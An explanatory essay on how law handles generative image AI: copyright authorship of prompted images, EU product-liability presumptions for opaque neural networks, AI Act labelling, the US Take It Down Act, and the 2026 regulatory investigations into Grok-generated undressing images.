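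Claimants usually prefer to sue the developer because it has more money than its users and one lawsuit is easier than thousands, but the developer may be abroad. Legal 500 discusses Axel Scheffler, the illustrator of *The Gruffalo*, who has threatened to sue AI companies over generated images of the character. He has suggested suing in Germany, where the ruling against OpenAI would presumably help him.

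The EU's highest court may settle part of this for text. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright in news articles. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

### Who is the author?

The unpredictability of image generators has most clearly affected claims of authorship, where it has counted against the user. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over an image to make them its authors.

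One of the Copyright Office's examples is a long prompt for a cat with glasses that smokes a pipe and reads the Sunday newspaper. The generator followed some of the instructions, but it also determined the cat's breed, colouring and pose, which the prompt hadn't mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The Office treats such a prompt as a set of ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the generator as the source of their expression. It takes the fact that identical prompts can produce different pictures as further evidence that the user lacks control.

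This last point fails if the user fixes the seed, although she still didn't choose what image that seed would produce. The Office's better argument is that her instructions don't determine everything in the picture.

The US Copyright Office doesn't think that rewriting a prompt many times makes the user an author of the image, since the user is only asking again. Some people had compared such users to Jackson Pollock, who couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock controlled the colours, the number of layers and the texture, and added each layer himself. This comparison is fair to someone who types prompts and picks a favourite, but less so to someone who adjusts an image region by region.

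The US Copyright Office accepts that work made partly with an image generator can qualify for copyright. A person who feeds in her own drawing keeps her rights in whatever parts of it remain visible in the result. She can also claim the creative selection and arrangement of generated pieces. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on this basis, after its maker had used an editing tool to replace many parts of a generated picture one at a time. In 2023 it refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* unless he disclaimed the part that Midjourney generated, although he said he had entered at least 624 prompts. Allen sued the Office in 2024.

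In the best-known court ruling, a federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that an author must be human. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register the copyright in a picture with his machine as its only author. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place. The courts didn't have to decide how much human control would be enough, because Thaler had claimed no creative contribution of his own in his application.

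A better understanding of the network might change the answer for some users. If a tool gave people separate, reliable controls for pose, colouring and lighting, which is a goal of the research on sparse features, more of the picture would reflect their choices. The Office left this possibility open because its conclusion about prompts applied to the technology of the time.

Under British law since 1988, by contrast, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The rule doesn't require control over the details, so it can apply even when the model is opaque, although it can be unclear whether the user or the developer made the arrangements. The government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

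### Proving a fault or a defect

An injured person usually has to prove that a company did something wrong and that this caused the harm, and both can be hard to prove when a trained network is involved. In the Getty case, the judge didn't reduce the claimant's burden to make up for this. Stability had decided not to call an engineer who had worked on its computing systems, and Getty asked her to infer that his evidence would have hurt the company. She declined to do so on the question of who had released the first version, because the documents suggested otherwise. In her view, a witness's absence could strengthen Getty's case only if Getty had already made one out with other evidence.

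It was easier to establish what Stability knew. The judge would have found, if it had mattered, that the company knew or had reason to believe that its training data included pictures taken without consent. In June 2022 its staff were discussing how to get "watermarks out of the dataset". An email of February 2023 described models that Stability couldn't release because they reproduced logos and copyrighted art. A court can use these messages as evidence of what people at the company knew without understanding how the network works.

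The EU's Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, includes rules of evidence that address opacity. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

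Under the directive, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present complex material in a form people can understand.

The directive also requires courts to presume some facts that the claimant can't prove. A court must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to disclose the evidence, if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court must presume that the defect caused it.

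The most important presumption for neural networks applies when these are not enough. The court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both, if two conditions hold:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after disclosure.
2. She shows that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was likely to have caused the damage, or both.

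The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. It adds that a claimant doesn't have to explain the system's particular features or how they make her case harder to prove. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

Suppose that a child asks a children's drawing app for a cartoon, sees something gruesome and develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder. The parents can't say which layer or training image produced the picture, but they could collect complaints from other families and show that ordinary requests sometimes produce similar pictures. A court could then order the company to disclose its test results. If the cause was likely but still too hard to prove, the court would presume it, and the company would have to show that the app was safe enough or that something else caused the illness. A company that had never tested the app would have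 little evidence to offer. The network's opacity therefore shifts the burden of proof to the company, although the parents must still show that a defect is likely.

The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may choose to remove this defence. The defence doesn't cover every defect that nobody can explain, because testing a large sample of pictures can reveal some of them.

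However, the directive doesn't help with most complaints about generated images. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and private data, but not a photographer's lost income or a politician's reputation. A woman whose face appears in a sexual image could use it only if the image made her ill or caused her other damage on the list. Makers may also argue that a harmful picture is information and not a fault in the software. The preamble says information is not a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software not supplied in the course of business, but a company that builds such a model into its own product is responsible for that product.

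In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it did. For systems that the EU doesn't class as high-risk, which would include most image generators, the presumption would have applied only when the court found the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage.

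The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person with a claim for defamation or lost income therefore depends on national rules, which vary. The withdrawal matters less for defamation, since someone who publishes a false picture can be liable however the network produced it. It matters more for a claim that careless training caused a particular output, because the model's opacity hides that causal link.

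### Duties that need no explanation of the network

Lawmakers can avoid most of these problems by regulating what a company does with its generator, or the generator's output. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as technically feasible. People and companies that use AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obviously artistic or satirical work. These rules took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market.

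A regulator can check compliance by generating pictures and running the detector on them. Disputes are likely to be about feasibility, because marks can easily disappear, but experts can test that too without examining the model's internals.

Some pictures are harmful even with a label. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act added bans aimed at AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026. Such a picture harms the victim through what it shows, however the network produced it, so an investigator has to establish its content and who made or used the system.

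In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from a genuine picture. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

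The Act places duties on people who publish images and platforms that host them, but not on the developer who trained the model. A person who generates a fake and shows it to nobody doesn't break this law. A prosecutor has to show that the defendant knowingly published the image, which requires evidence about the defendant, not the model. A victim who wants an image removed doesn't have to identify the model or prove that one was involved, because the duty to remove it covers both real and generated images.

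Regulators had to apply such rules to a serious case in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It asked whether X had assessed the risk that people in the UK would see illegal content, taken appropriate steps to prevent this, and removed such content quickly. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act. The Act obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission wanted to know whether X had done so before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. California's attorney general also began an investigation, and in February Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry into the use of personal data.

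These questions all concern the company's decisions. It is easy to check whether a risk assessment existed before the launch, when it was written and what it contained. Under British law, Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing in these duties, without proving that a particular weight or training picture caused a particular image.

X can't easily claim that the network was beyond its control. Within days of the first investigations, the company announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The measures may not have worked, but X introduced them without waiting for an explanation of the network.
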